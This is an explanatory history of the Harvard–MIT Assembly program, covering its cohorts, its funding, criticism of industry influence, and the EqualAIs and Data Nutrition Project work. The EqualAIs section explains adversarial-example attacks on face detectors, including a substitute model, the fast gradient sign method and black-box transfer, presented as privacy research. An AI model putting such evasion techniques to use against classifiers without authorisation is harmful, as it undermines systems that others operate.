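# The Assembly program at Berkman Klein and the MIT Media Lab, 2017 to 2019: participants and projects

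## What was Assembly, and who took part?

Assembly was a program at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for people working in or near technology. Each spring from 2017 to 2019, it brought around twenty of them to Cambridge, Massachusetts, taught them a short course, set them one broad problem and gave them twelve weeks to build something in response. Most were programmers, product managers, policy staff or researchers. The 2017 cohort worked on digital security. The 2018 and 2019 cohorts worked on artificial intelligence and produced ten projects between them.

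The Assembly pilot was formally a program of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and the MIT Media Lab became co-host in 2018. The Berkman Klein Center studies law and policy for the internet, writes software and runs a legal clinic. At the Media Lab, engineers, designers and artists build experimental technology. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, led Assembly. It grew out of his idea for a hackathon that would last months instead of a weekend, according to the center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017*. Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, taught the course with him.

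### Format

The pilot began in January 2017 and lasted fifteen weeks. It opened with a two-week course on internet law and policy, which the cohort took alongside graduate students from Harvard and MIT. A week-long design sprint followed, and then the members split into teams for twelve weeks of development. An advisory board of senior people from universities and industry guided the teams every two weeks.

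Later rounds kept these parts but rearranged them. The 2018 round started on 22 January. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort*, two weeks of design work and team-building came before the course. The 2019 round started later, on 11 March, with two weeks for learning, generating ideas and forming teams before the usual twelve weeks. That cohort presented its work publicly on 13 June at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Cambridge.

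The organizers wanted people who could make things. The Berkman Klein Center's *Join Our 2018 AI Assembly Cohort!* (2017) offered 15 to 20 places and asked for data scientists, app developers, product managers, interface designers and communications people. It did not list lawyers or ethicists, although Gretchen Greene, who joined as a computer vision scientist, was also an attorney.

### The 2017 pilot

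The pilot focused on how to get past a world in which nearly every computer and network is insecure. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the Berkman Klein Assembly 2017 Cohort* lists seventeen people, including a product manager from the payments company Square, the chief technology officer of UNICEF's innovation center and a freelance security reporter; the center later counted sixteen members, and Assembly's website has biographies for fifteen. One member, Nathan Freitas, ran the Guardian Project, a collective that writes privacy software for phones. Like many such developers, he could not tell whether people managed to use his apps, and he did not want to install a commercial analytics package that logs everything and sends it to a third party. His team built Clean Insights, a measurement toolkit for app developers. Freitas explained in *Clean Insights*, a podcast episode from May 2020,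 that the app stores measurements on the phone and sends them in a batch, perhaps once a week. The toolkit can add random noise first, so that no single reading reveals much about one person but the totals stay accurate. Freitas also wanted consent to be narrower than a single yes or no at the start. For example, an app that detects a fault might ask to measure for the next five minutes. After the pilot, the code remained a test version for Android while he looked for funding. In *We started with consent*, Hess, another pilot member, dates the next round of support, from the media non-profit Internews, to 2020–2022.

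### The turn to AI, and the money behind it

For 2018, Zittrain and Ito taught a new course on the ethics and governance of AI. The syllabus in Assembly's *2018 Class* runs from algorithms that make decisions about people to the balance between regulation and innovation. Much of what the teams later built depends on a few ideas from machine learning. A model is a program that gets its behavior from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A classifier is a model that puts an input into a category, such as "face" or "no face" for a photograph. If the training data contain few examples of a group of people, the classifier will tend to make more mistakes about that group, and nothing in the program's code will show why.

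The change of theme came with a funder. From 2018 Assembly formed part of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a combined research effort and philanthropic fund with the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab as its anchor institutions. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Initiative in 2022 for the consultancy Caribou Digital, put the money raised at $26 million. Luminate, an organization that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group set up, gave $10 million, and so did Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. The Knight Foundation added $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million. (At the launch the Berkman Klein Center had given the total as $27 million.)

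The Initiative awarded about $23 million of this to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. The two hosts received $14,482,436, or roughly 62% of the money awarded. They spent it on many in-house projects, including Assembly, so the figure doesn't show how much Assembly cost.

Etulain and her colleagues wrote the main outside evaluation of the funding's effects, which covers the Initiative as a whole. They reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed the grantees and held 30 interviews. The Initiative had only an implicit theory of change (an account of how its spending should lead to its goals), so they reconstructed one and judged the results against it. Much of the evidence is self-reported by grantees.

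The grantees produced over 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic ones, citations ranged from zero to 985. A third had at least 100, and nearly a third had five or fewer. About a third of the grantees could give examples of informing governments or companies, and about a quarter linked a specific change in policy or practice to their work. Seven grantees reported nothing beyond their outputs, but together they had received only 6% of the money. People in the field disagreed about whether the Initiative had helped create a real community around AI ethics.

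The evaluation's findings about products matter more for a program like Assembly, but they are limited. Etulain and colleagues found references to 21 AI products that grantees had prototyped or improved with the Initiative's support. They had too little information, from the Initiative's files or the web, to properly review uptake, and they could not always tell whether a product was still active. The clear successes came from organizations that already had users. MuckRock, which makes tools for journalists, reported 4,000 newsrooms and 70,000 registered users on its platform. An Assembly team, by contrast, began as a few people who barely knew each other, with twelve weeks and no customers. One has to check project by project whether anyone used what these teams built.

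### The 2018 and 2019 cohorts

The announcements list 21 people for 2018 and 17 for 2019. The table groups them by their main employer at the time. Doctoral students, university fellows and researchers at teaching hospitals count as academic, and the self-employed count as industry. The table distinguishes industry from non-profits by the employer's legal form at the time.

| Employer at the time | 2018 | 2019 | Examples |
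|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 7 | Google, Samsung, DeepMind, Indeed |
| Academia | 9 | 5 | MIT, Harvard, University of Washington |
| Government | 1 | 2 | U.S. Digital Service, U.S. Navy |
| Non-profit or international body | 3 | 2 | UNICEF, OpenAI, Open Data Charter |
| Media | 0 | 1 | Harvard Business Review |
| Not stated | 1 | 0 | |
| Total | 21 | 17 | |

Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, joined the 2018 cohort. He is counted here with the non-profits because his biography on Assembly's website describes OpenAI as a non-profit AI research company. If OpenAI is treated as part of the technology industry instead, the count becomes eight from industry and two from non-profits.

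A few other placements are debatable. The Berkman Klein Center announced Josh Joseph as chief science officer of Alpha Features, while the program's site lists him as a researcher at the Media Lab. The center's *Announcing the 2019 Assembly Cohort* describes Jeff Wen as a "data scientist and tinkerer" and gives no employer, but he counts as industry because Assembly's biography gives his job at Pixability, an advertising technology startup. One member from 2018 goes by the single name Francisco and gives no employer.

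Even the total for 2018 is uncertain. The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* gives the number of members as 19, and the program's site has 19 biographies, but Assembly's overview of that year still gives 21. The two people without biographies are Aaron Plasek, a doctoral student in history at Columbia, and Bogdana Rakova, a research engineer at Samsung, whom the site lists as a mentor. Probably neither took part as a full member in the end. Leaving them out removes one person from academia and one from industry, and changes little else.

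Few participants came from government. Kasia Chmielinski joined in 2018 from the U.S. Digital Service, a technology unit at the White House. The 2019 cohort included Carl Governale, a Navy SEAL officer from the Naval Special Warfare Command's office for future concepts, and Joseph Williams, who advised Washington's governor, Jay Inslee, on the technology sector. The cohorts also included people from outside government, such as Daniel Pedraza, a data strategist at UNICEF, in 2018, and Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at the AI lab DeepMind, in 2019.

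Six of the nine academics in the 2018 cohort worked or studied at Harvard or MIT, two of them inside the Media Lab. Pete Krafft, a postdoctoral fellow in the 2019 cohort, was about to start a faculty job at the Oxford Internet Institute. Some participants stayed involved. Freitas and Rachel Kalmar, both from the pilot, later joined the advisory board, as did Joseph, by then at MIT's Quest for Intelligence. J.M. Porup, the security reporter from 2017, became a mentor. Chmielinski stayed with the dataset-labeling project that began in the 2018 cohort and spoke for it when the evaluators called in late 2021.

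### Industry's influence

Six of the 38 people, three in each year, worked for Google or for DeepMind, which Google had bought. No other company had more than one. Google's share is relevant to a criticism published six months after the 2019 cohort finished. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame argued that the whole academic field of "ethical AI", with Ito and the Initiative's fund near its center, had served a lobbying effort by technology companies. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group at the Media Lab and left in August 2019.

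Ochigame argued that governments can respond to a troubling technology in three ways: leave it to voluntary principles, pass mild rules that require technical adjustments such as tests for bias, or restrict or ban it. Companies can accept the first two but oppose bans. For example, San Francisco and three other cities banned face recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for laws that required bias testing. By this argument, research that treats the problem as a matter of fairness or better data suits the companies, whatever the researchers intend, and a university's name makes that research more credible.

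Much of the evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded and the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the scores outright, and objected that the draft treated the scores as a technical problem to fix with better data. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" what the lab tried to say, but the lab remained a member.

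This part of the case holds up fairly well. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, and gave as its reason that it had not found the member companies changing their attitude. The step from there to the Initiative is harder, and Assembly never comes up in Ochigame's essay. There are links, though. B Cavello of the 2019 cohort worked at the Partnership. Tim Hwang, the Initiative's first director, had led Google's public policy work on AI, and he was a mentor to the 2018 cohort. Some $20 million of the Initiative's $26 million came from Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and from Omidyar's organization. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the article discloses.)

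The Initiative's leaders saw themselves as doing the opposite. Zittrain told the Caribou Digital evaluators that he worried advances in AI would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs", and the evaluators wrote that the Initiative's vision included being a counterweight to industry. In its annual report for 2017–2018, the Berkman Klein Center presented the university as a "countervailing force" to governments and platforms. Some of the spending fits that description. The Initiative funded the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign against face surveillance in Massachusetts, and the evaluators cite a ban there, the restrictive kind of law Ochigame wanted, among the policy changes that grantees linked to their work. Kade Crockford of the ACLU also sat on Assembly's advisory board. But advocacy groups received only about 5% of the Initiative's money.

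One in six Assembly members is a noticeable share but far from control. A count by current employer also misses looser ties. Jonnie Penn, a historian of AI in the 2018 cohort, held a Google policy fellowship, and Amy Zhang, a computer scientist at MIT, had a Google doctoral fellowship. Chmielinski and Kathy Pham had both worked at Google earlier. But Ochigame's argument is less about who took part than about which remedies come to seem natural, and the ten projects differ in the remedies they offer. A label for datasets and a deck of prompt cards for AI developers are voluntary adjustments that companies can accept, unlike a tool that hides faces from recognition software or a map of who does surveillance research. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted Ochigame's essay in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection on ethics and the AI industry.

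### After 2019

The organizers announced in July 2019, in the Berkman Klein Center's *What We Created During Assembly 2019* (2019), that the next cohort would work on disinformation from a cybersecurity angle. Later that year, Ito resigned from MIT and several boards after revelations about his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier whom prosecutors had charged with sex trafficking.

In its fifth year, the program recruited mostly from earlier cohorts. The 2021 Project Fellowship, held online, brought back five teams that had continued their projects after their first round. Clean Insights returned from 2017. The Data Nutrition Project, which makes the dataset labels, and EqualAIs, the face-hiding tool, came from 2018. AI Blindspot, which makes the prompt cards, came from 2019, and Disinfodex, a database of disinformation campaigns that platforms had taken down, came from 2020. Twenty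 fellows took part, and each team had an adviser. Many of the projects had received outside funding by then, including small grants from an Assembly Accelerator Fund that the Initiative's fund supported, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort*. The fellowship closed with a public showcase on 17 May 2021.

The 2021 roster is a rough measure of who continued the work. Eleven of the 38 people from the two AI cohorts were on it, seven from 2018 and four from 2019. None of the six people from Google and DeepMind was on it.

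## What did the 2018 cohort build, and how did EqualAIs work?

The 2018 cohort finished six projects. The Berkman Klein Center described three of them in its 2017–2018 annual report: a playbook for cities that want to buy or build AI systems, a "nutrition label" for datasets, and EqualAIs, a tool meant to keep face recognition software from working on photos posted online. MediaWell's *Call for Applications*, a reprint of the notice that recruited the 2019 cohort, lists the same three "among other projects".

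No names, teams or results have turned up for the other three. The annual report refers readers to a page on Assembly's website for the full set, but that page no longer opens, and the members' biographies on the site don't list who built what.

The playbook's team is missing too. One possible lead is a *Municipal Government Automated Decision-Making Systems Playbook* from Harvard, listed in the bibliography of the Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022), by Etulain and her colleagues. Phillip Chertoff, Jeff Fossett, Saffron Huang, Yonadav Shavit and Irene Solaiman wrote the Harvard playbook, and none of them was in the 2018 cohort. It could be a later version of the Assembly playbook or a separate project on the same subject.

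Only two of the 2018 projects have a substantial public record. The dataset label grew into the Data Nutrition Project. EqualAIs produced a website and open code, and led to a successor.

### The EqualAIs team and its records request

EqualAIs had six members. Daniel Pedraza managed the project, and Dhaval Adjodah, Gretchen Greene, Josh Joseph, Thom Miano and a member known only as Francisco were its machine learning engineers. Kade Crockford of the ACLU and Kendra Albert of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic advised them.

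The team explained on its website, equalAIs, that cameras were everywhere and that face recognition had become cheap enough to run on their footage automatically. Whoever ran it could learn where people went and when, whom they met, what they liked, and something about their mood and health. The team expected people watched this way to speak, assemble and worship less freely. It also warned that the U.S. government was compiling a national face database in which 80% of the entries came from sources unrelated to arrests, such as driver's licenses and passports. Technology companies had even larger databases, and the team thought stalking, identity theft and psychological manipulation were foreseeable results.

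Besides building the photo tool, the team gave public talks, published its code, and looked into rules or industry standards that would let people opt out of face tagging. It also filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask a U.S. federal agency for its records. According to MIT Media Lab's *EqualAIs*, the team and its partners in the request, including the ACLU, asked how U.S. Customs used face recognition algorithms.

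Neither the team's website nor the Media Lab's project page reports a reply from Customs, so it is unknown whether the agency ever answered. The subject was still well chosen. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, note that the photos border officers take of foreign travelers go into a larger Homeland Security database, where they can help to identify the same people later. Greene also covered airports and borders in a public talk on the project, which appears in InfoQ's *Facial Recognition* listing.

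### What the tool attacked

Face detection determines whether and where a face appears in an image, while face recognition matches that face to a particular person. The EqualAIs team often used "facial recognition" for both, but its tool attacked detection.

The survey by Wenger and colleagues shows why this could work. It divides a face recognition system into five stages. First, the operator collects photos. Second, software finds each face and crops out the background. Third, the operator trains or buys a neural network that turns each cropped face into a list of numbers, so that photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people don't. Fourth, a reference database stores these lists for people whose names the operator already knows. Fifth, the system turns a new photo into a list of numbers, finds the closest entry in the database, and reports a match if the two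 are close enough.

Detection belongs to the second stage. If the detector finds no face in a photo, the software has nothing to crop or compare. A successful attack on detection could therefore keep a photo out of the reference database, or keep the system from identifying someone in a new photo. The attack only makes sense against automatic processing of photos in bulk, because an operator who cares about a particular photo can still crop the face by hand.

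### How the attack worked

EqualAIs relied on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them but people still see them correctly. The team's website mentions earlier cases in which researchers made models classify a cat as guacamole and a toy turtle as a rifle. EqualAIs aimed to make a model classify a photo of a person, with high confidence, as containing no face.

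An attacker normally needs access to a model's internals to compute such a change. The team had no such access to commercial face detectors, so it trained its own stand-in, which researchers call a substitute model. An image that fools the substitute will often fool other models that learned a similar task.

The team built its training data from two public collections, according to the code notes in equalAIs' repository. The first was Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 13,233 photos of 5,749 people. The second was CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 color images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes of 6,000, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The team cropped the borders of the face photos and shrank them to the same size as the CIFAR-10 images. It then picked 6,000 faces at random to match the size of the other classes and set aside the remaining 7,233. The team named the resulting eleven-class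 dataset CIFAR-11.

After training the substitute model on this, the team used the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. The formula is short:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and y is the correct label, "face". J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows how the loss would change if each pixel value went up a little. The method uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, and moves every value by the same small step ε in the direction that increases the loss, which produces the new image x'.

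Training uses the same calculation to adjust the model's internal weights, rather than the images, and make the loss smaller. The attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. It succeeds if the model classifies the face as any of the other ten classes, although other attacks aim for one particular wrong answer.

It may seem odd that changes too small to notice can have this effect. The explanation is that there are very many of them and they all push in the same direction. A color image of 32×32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. Suppose that a very simple model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a "face" score. Suppose also that the weights have an average size of 0.05, ignoring their signs, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack moves each value by 0.01, which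 is about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It moves a value down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, so every change lowers the score. The total drop is

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5.

If the score is a log-odds, as in many simple classifiers, a drop of 1.5 can lower the model's confidence that an image contains a face from 82% to about 50%. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.05 and each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.03.

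Real neural networks are not this simple, but the team pointed out that designers make them behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. Images are an easy target because they have so many pixels. If the number of pixels doubles and the weights keep the same average size, the score shifts twice as far, even though no pixel changes more than before.

### Did it fool real detectors?

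The team tested the attack in three steps, trying the altered images first on its own substitute model, then on face detectors running on its own computers, and finally on online face detection services. In the last two steps, it treated the detectors as black boxes, meaning it could see only their outputs.

The third test is the most important and the hardest for the method. The substitute model had learned to sort tiny images in which a face fills the frame. A detector has to search a full-size photo for faces at different positions and sizes, so an attack that fools the substitute model may not fool the detector.

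The team reported that its prototype worked. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary, it succeeded in "attacking the major APIs' facial recognition classifiers". (An API is the interface through which other programs use an online service.) The summary doesn't name the services or give a success rate, and the repository's notes list the tests without scores, so it is unclear whether the attack hid nearly every face or only some, or how visible the changes had to be. The team's website claims that such an attack makes recognition "technically impossible" unless the classifier's owner takes deliberate countermeasures. That claim is too strong, and the same page acknowledges that the attack may work "only partially or briefly".

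### The watermark and the hidden message

A user chose a photo in the browser, downloaded a copy with adversarial changes and posted it on social media. According to Cloak & Pixel's *equalAIs*, a later description by the project's successor, the tool also added a visible watermark and a hidden message, both refusing consent to face recognition.

The message was hidden using steganography, a way of storing data in an image without visibly changing it. It began, "I do not consent to use of face detection on this image", and extended the refusal to any derivatives. Software was meant to read the message and not run face detection on the photo. But when the team published its code, it had not yet released the service for decoding the message, so even a willing company had no ready-made way to comply.

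The adversarial changes don't need anyone's cooperation, which the team gave as a reason for choosing them. The watermark and the message work only if companies respect them, either by choice or because a law or industry standard requires it. The team designed the combination with such rules in mind. If the rules were ever adopted, the message would matter more than the adversarial changes, because it would keep working as detectors improved.

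### The limits, and what later research adds

The first weakness the team acknowledged in its tool was that a detector's owner can retrain the detector. An owner who knows about an attack can add correctly labeled altered photos to the training data, and the detector will learn to find those faces. The team thought this defense was limited, because it protects only against the kind of attack the owner already knows and tends to make the detector slightly worse on ordinary photos. The attacker can then come up with another kind of attack. In 2018 nobody had found a strong general defense, and nobody knew whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in the long run.

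However, when the attacker changes the method, photos that are already online keep their old protection. An operator who saved a photo protected in 2018 can run every later detector on it. In 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this argument on Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photos so that a recognition system learns the wrong features for a person. They found that an operator could train a model to resist the changes or wait for better models to come out. Those tools attack a later stage than EqualAIs did, so the results don't carry over directly. But in both cases operators can improve their models while the photos they saved stay the same, which makes retraining a more serious objection than the team's answer suggests.

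The second limit is that the tool protects only photos that its user alters before posting, not pictures that friends, employers, shops or government agencies take and upload. Wenger and colleagues list driver's license and passport photos among the usual sources for reference databases, and police body cameras, mug shots and company surveillance systems among the sources of the faces that operators want to identify. The government database that worried the EqualAIs team consisted largely of such official pictures. The tool is better suited to countering companies like Clearview AI, which had copied more than 3 billion images from public sources on the web, but even one unaltered photo on a friend's page may be enough for such a company to identify the user.

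The third limit is image quality. Some attacks are invisible, but others leave visible marks, and a watermark degrades the image further. Image quality affects whether people will use a tool. Wenger and her colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were more willing to adopt privacy tools that required little sacrifice, and their survey covers only tools that change photos slightly.

The survey also describes a limit that the team did not list. Tools of this kind assume that the operator is processing faces in bulk and is not looking for anyone in particular. According to the survey, current tools would probably fail against an operator who really wants to find one person and might, for example, hire a private investigator. This may be the most important limit for someone hiding from a stalker or a determined government.

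The team replied that the tool could be useful even if it worked badly, because its existence would support a conversation about whether people should have a choice in how others use their faces. This is a reasonable defense of a twelve-week prototype, but it is hard to test. Interest in such tools did grow. Wenger and her colleagues counted more than a dozen new ones in the year before their survey. They attribute the growth mainly to reports about Clearview and similar companies, increasing government use of facial recognition, and published criticism of the systems' bias. Most of the tools remained research prototypes.

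Changes in the law came from elsewhere too. The ACLU's campaign in Massachusetts used part of its $500,000 grant from the Initiative to hire a lawyer, and the Knight Foundation's evaluation credits the campaign with contributing to eight local bans on face surveillance. A ban on government use also covers photos that other people take, which EqualAIs could not. The evaluation doesn't link the bans to EqualAIs, and the only visible link between the campaign and the team is Crockford. The evaluation omits the tool from its list of products but includes it elsewhere among the Media Lab's applied research, misnamed "AIEquals".

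### Cloak & Pixel

Three of the six members, Greene, Miano and Pedraza, returned for the 2021 Project Fellowship with Zittrain as their adviser. They were still called EqualAIs when the Berkman Klein Center announced the fellowship in January. By the closing event in May they had changed their name to Cloak & Pixel, according to the center's *Assembly Project Fellowship Showcase* (2021).

On its website, Cloak & Pixel, the team said that in the new project it would look at face detection and recognition more broadly, develop other ways to press for responsible use, and explain the risks so that ordinary people could make better decisions. The team was moving away from the photo filter and toward the public debate that it had always given as its fallback justification. Little seems to have followed. The site lists two entries, one for EqualAIs and one called "The Broken Shield", dated 7 May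 2021, ten days before the closing event.

EqualAIs is now among the MIT Media Lab's archived projects. Its website is still up and describes the tool, but gives no user numbers. The code is public. The accompanying notes describe cleanup and documentation as "pending" and still list the service for decoding the hidden message as forthcoming. The team's recommended setup runs on Python 3.5, which the programming language's developers stopped supporting in 2020.

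## How does the Data Nutrition Project label datasets, and what has it become?

The Data Nutrition Project, the other 2018 project with a long public record, wanted developers to check their data for problems before training a model. Developers often look for bias only after they have built a model, and sometimes after people have started to rely on it. If the training data turn out to be at fault, much of the work is wasted, and the model may already have hurt someone. The project proposed a Dataset Nutrition Label, a standard summary of a dataset's contents, origin and known problems. Developers would read it before training a model, as shoppers read the nutrition label on packaged food.

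*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) described the idea and a first prototype. Two of its five authors, Sarah Holland and Kasia Chmielinski, gave Assembly as their affiliation. Ahmed Hosny worked at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, and Sarah Newman came from metaLAB, a Harvard group that makes art about technology. The fifth author, Josh Joseph, was also on the EqualAIs team.

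The authors had looked into what food labels achieved. A 1990 law made these labels compulsory on many foods in the United States, whereas the dataset label was voluntary. In later surveys, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at food labels when deciding what to buy or eat, and about a third had stopped buying a food because of its label.

The team also ran an anonymous online survey of people who work with data. About 47% said they did some kind of analysis before building a model, but 74% said their organization had no explicit best practices for it. Some 59% relied mainly on experience and on teaching themselves through tutorials, blogs and online competitions. Holland and colleagues recommended a more rigorous survey, because theirs reached few people and too many respondents were Americans and Europeans in the private sector.

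### The 2018 prototype

The team tried the label on Dollars for Docs, a database from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica that covers payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals. The prototype label had seven modules and described a sample of 500 rows.

| Module | Contents | What it showed for Dollars for Docs |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File format, size, license, dates, share of missing cells | 18 columns, 5.2% of cells missing |
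| Provenance | Who collected and published the data | A federal health agency released the data and ProPublica compiled them |
| Variables | A description of each column | Different doses of one drug count as a single product |
| Statistics | Most and least frequent values, averages, gaps | The blood thinner Xarelto fills 200 of the 500 rows |
| Pair plots | A graph of any two columns the reader picks | Payments by state, with California and New York standing out |
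| Probabilistic model | Synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset | The states where payments for a rarely listed drug are most likely |
| Ground truth correlations | Comparison with outside figures that the label's author treats as correct | Slightly higher payments in whiter areas, slightly lower in rural ones |

Only the metadata module was required. People had to write most of the first three modules by hand, while software could generate the statistics and pair plots automatically.

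The metadata module gives the period of the data as August 2013 to December 2015, but in the statistics module 495 of the 500 rows are from 2014 and the other five have no year. A developer who read only the metadata could train a model on this sample without realizing that it covers one year of payments rather than more than two. The median payment is $14 but the mean is $134.21, so a few large payments must be raising the average.

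The last module deals most directly with bias. A developer may delete the column for race and leave in the zip code, from which a model can often work out race anyway. To help catch this, the module takes figures by zip code from the 2010 census and calculates the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

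Here xᵢ could be the total payments in one zip code and yᵢ the share of its residents who are white, while x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all zip codes. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. The module doesn't explain the correlations it finds. For example, rural areas may get less money because they have fewer doctors and teaching hospitals, and the developer would have to look into that separately.

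The prototype handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. The team also worried that comparing a dataset with a flawed outside benchmark could do harm, and suggested giving the benchmarks their own labels.

### From statistics to intended uses

After the launch, the team asked dataset owners, data scientists and product managers what they thought of the label. One complaint was that a single fixed label couldn't suit everyone, since people use the same dataset for different things. Data scientists also said that they came to a dataset with a particular use in mind and often lacked the time or expertise to find the problems relevant to it.

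The team therefore built the second version, in 2020, around the reader's purpose. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes three panes. The first is an overview. In the second, the reader picks a use for the data and then the kind of prediction the model should make, and the label displays the alerts that matter for that combination. The third describes what the dataset contains and how its owners collected it and manage it.

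Each alert has a color. According to *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, a guide on the project's website, red means there is no known remedy, as with missing data, and yellow means there is one. A restriction on use is yellow, for instance, because the developer can follow the license. Green marks background information that needs no remedy. The overview also has nine badges for quick questions, such as whether the data describe people and whether anyone has done an ethical review.

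The new design dropped the automatic statistics, though the team expected to bring them back in a later version. The team now had to work out the uses and alerts with dataset owners and subject experts, one dataset at a time. A third generation followed in 2022, with a list of intended and high-risk uses. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reported that the project was still working toward quantitative summaries.

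### A label for skin lesions

Li and colleagues made a label for SLICE-3D, a public collection of more than 400,000 images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centers. The images are crops from full-body photographs and look roughly like smartphone pictures. The collection was used in a 2024 contest that drew more than 13,000 entrants, who built models to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones.

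The authors made the label by answering about 60 questions in the project's online Label Maker, using the dataset's documentation and correspondence with its curators. Two dermatologists reviewed the draft, and the Data Nutrition Project approved the final version.

Suppose a company wants to build an app that uses phone photos of moles to decide who should see a doctor soon. The label lists this sort of triage as a suitable use, but it also lists several problems: the numbers of benign and malignant lesions are very uneven, the resolution is low even for a phone, and some rare diagnoses, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, are absent. The company should therefore not use the data for an app that diagnoses rare lesions. Skin tone is undocumented, and the label cautions against using a model trained on these images for people with darker skin.

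That last gap is serious because, without skin tones, the company can't easily use this dataset to measure whether its app makes more mistakes on dark skin, let alone correct them. Chmielinski said in an interview, Stanford PACS's *Kasia Chmielinski* (2023), that nobody can test for bias if nobody collects demographic data. The automatic statistics of 2018 would probably have missed the problem, since software that summarizes a table's columns doesn't detect a missing one. This is the best argument for the shift to human judgment, despite the labor it requires.

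The SLICE-3D label grew out of a longer collaboration with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. By 2020 the project and the center were working on labels for earlier collections of melanoma images. Etulain and colleagues reported that, in this work, none of the major dermatology datasets the project had assessed was representative in skin color. Their source was a November 2021 interview with Chmielinski, and they don't list the datasets or give any counts.

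Other evidence also supports the claim from the interview, which is very probably right. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* cites a review of public skin cancer images in which only 11 of 2,436 showed either of the two darkest skin types on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) estimated skin tone from the images and found severe underrepresentation of darker skin, including in the 2020 melanoma collection that the project had labeled.

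Memorial Sloan Kettering has since gathered some of the missing information. In 2023 and 2024 its researchers recruited 64 patients, balanced across the six skin types, for the 4,879 images in the ISIC Archive's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*. The set is for testing how reliably people can record skin tone, and 64 patients are far too few to fill the gaps in the big collections.

### Who writes labels, and who reads them?

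Labels take a lot of work to make. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides nutrition labels and other documentation for three popular datasets, concludes that this approach doesn't scale when resources are limited, and introduces a shorter format for the rest. Li and colleagues concede that some dataset owners may not have the resources for the manual work and expert review.

*Dataset Nutrition Label*, an undated case study from the Harvard Kennedy School, puts the number of public datasets in the millions and mentions the project's plans to automate the labels and to make 10 to 20 new ones for popular Harvard datasets. Software can fill in file sizes and averages, but judging which uses are safe is much harder to automate, and that judgment is what made the SLICE-3D label useful.

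A label's reliability also depends on its author's honesty. The 2018 team wanted anyone to be able to write a label, and suggested including the author's identity and connection to the dataset. Chmielinski and colleagues later acknowledged that someone might use a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known problems. They thought this was impossible with the 2020 version, presumably because the project was making those labels itself, but possible with future versions.

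Now that others can draft labels, the main safeguard is the project's own review. Veronica Rotemberg, who co-wrote the SLICE-3D label, leads the AI working group of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which organized the contest. It is encouraging that people so close to the data published its faults, although nothing forced them to. Private data are a harder case, because outsiders who can't see the data would have to trust the certified labels that the Data Nutrition Project offers to build for companies' own datasets.

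Developers may not read the labels. The redesign was partly meant to address this by showing busy readers only the alerts for one use. But Li and colleagues write that the labels' effect on which datasets people choose, and on how well their models work, "remains underexplored". They give the number of contest entrants but don't report how many people read the label. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* listed user research with data scientists among the plans for 2023 and beyond, but the 2025 paper contains no results from such research.

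Examples of the project's labels are easier to find than evidence that people read them. Besides the skin images, the project has labeled or worked on labels for state-level COVID-19 figures, housing complaints in New York and LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and text that developers have used to train large AI models.

### Labels and datasheets

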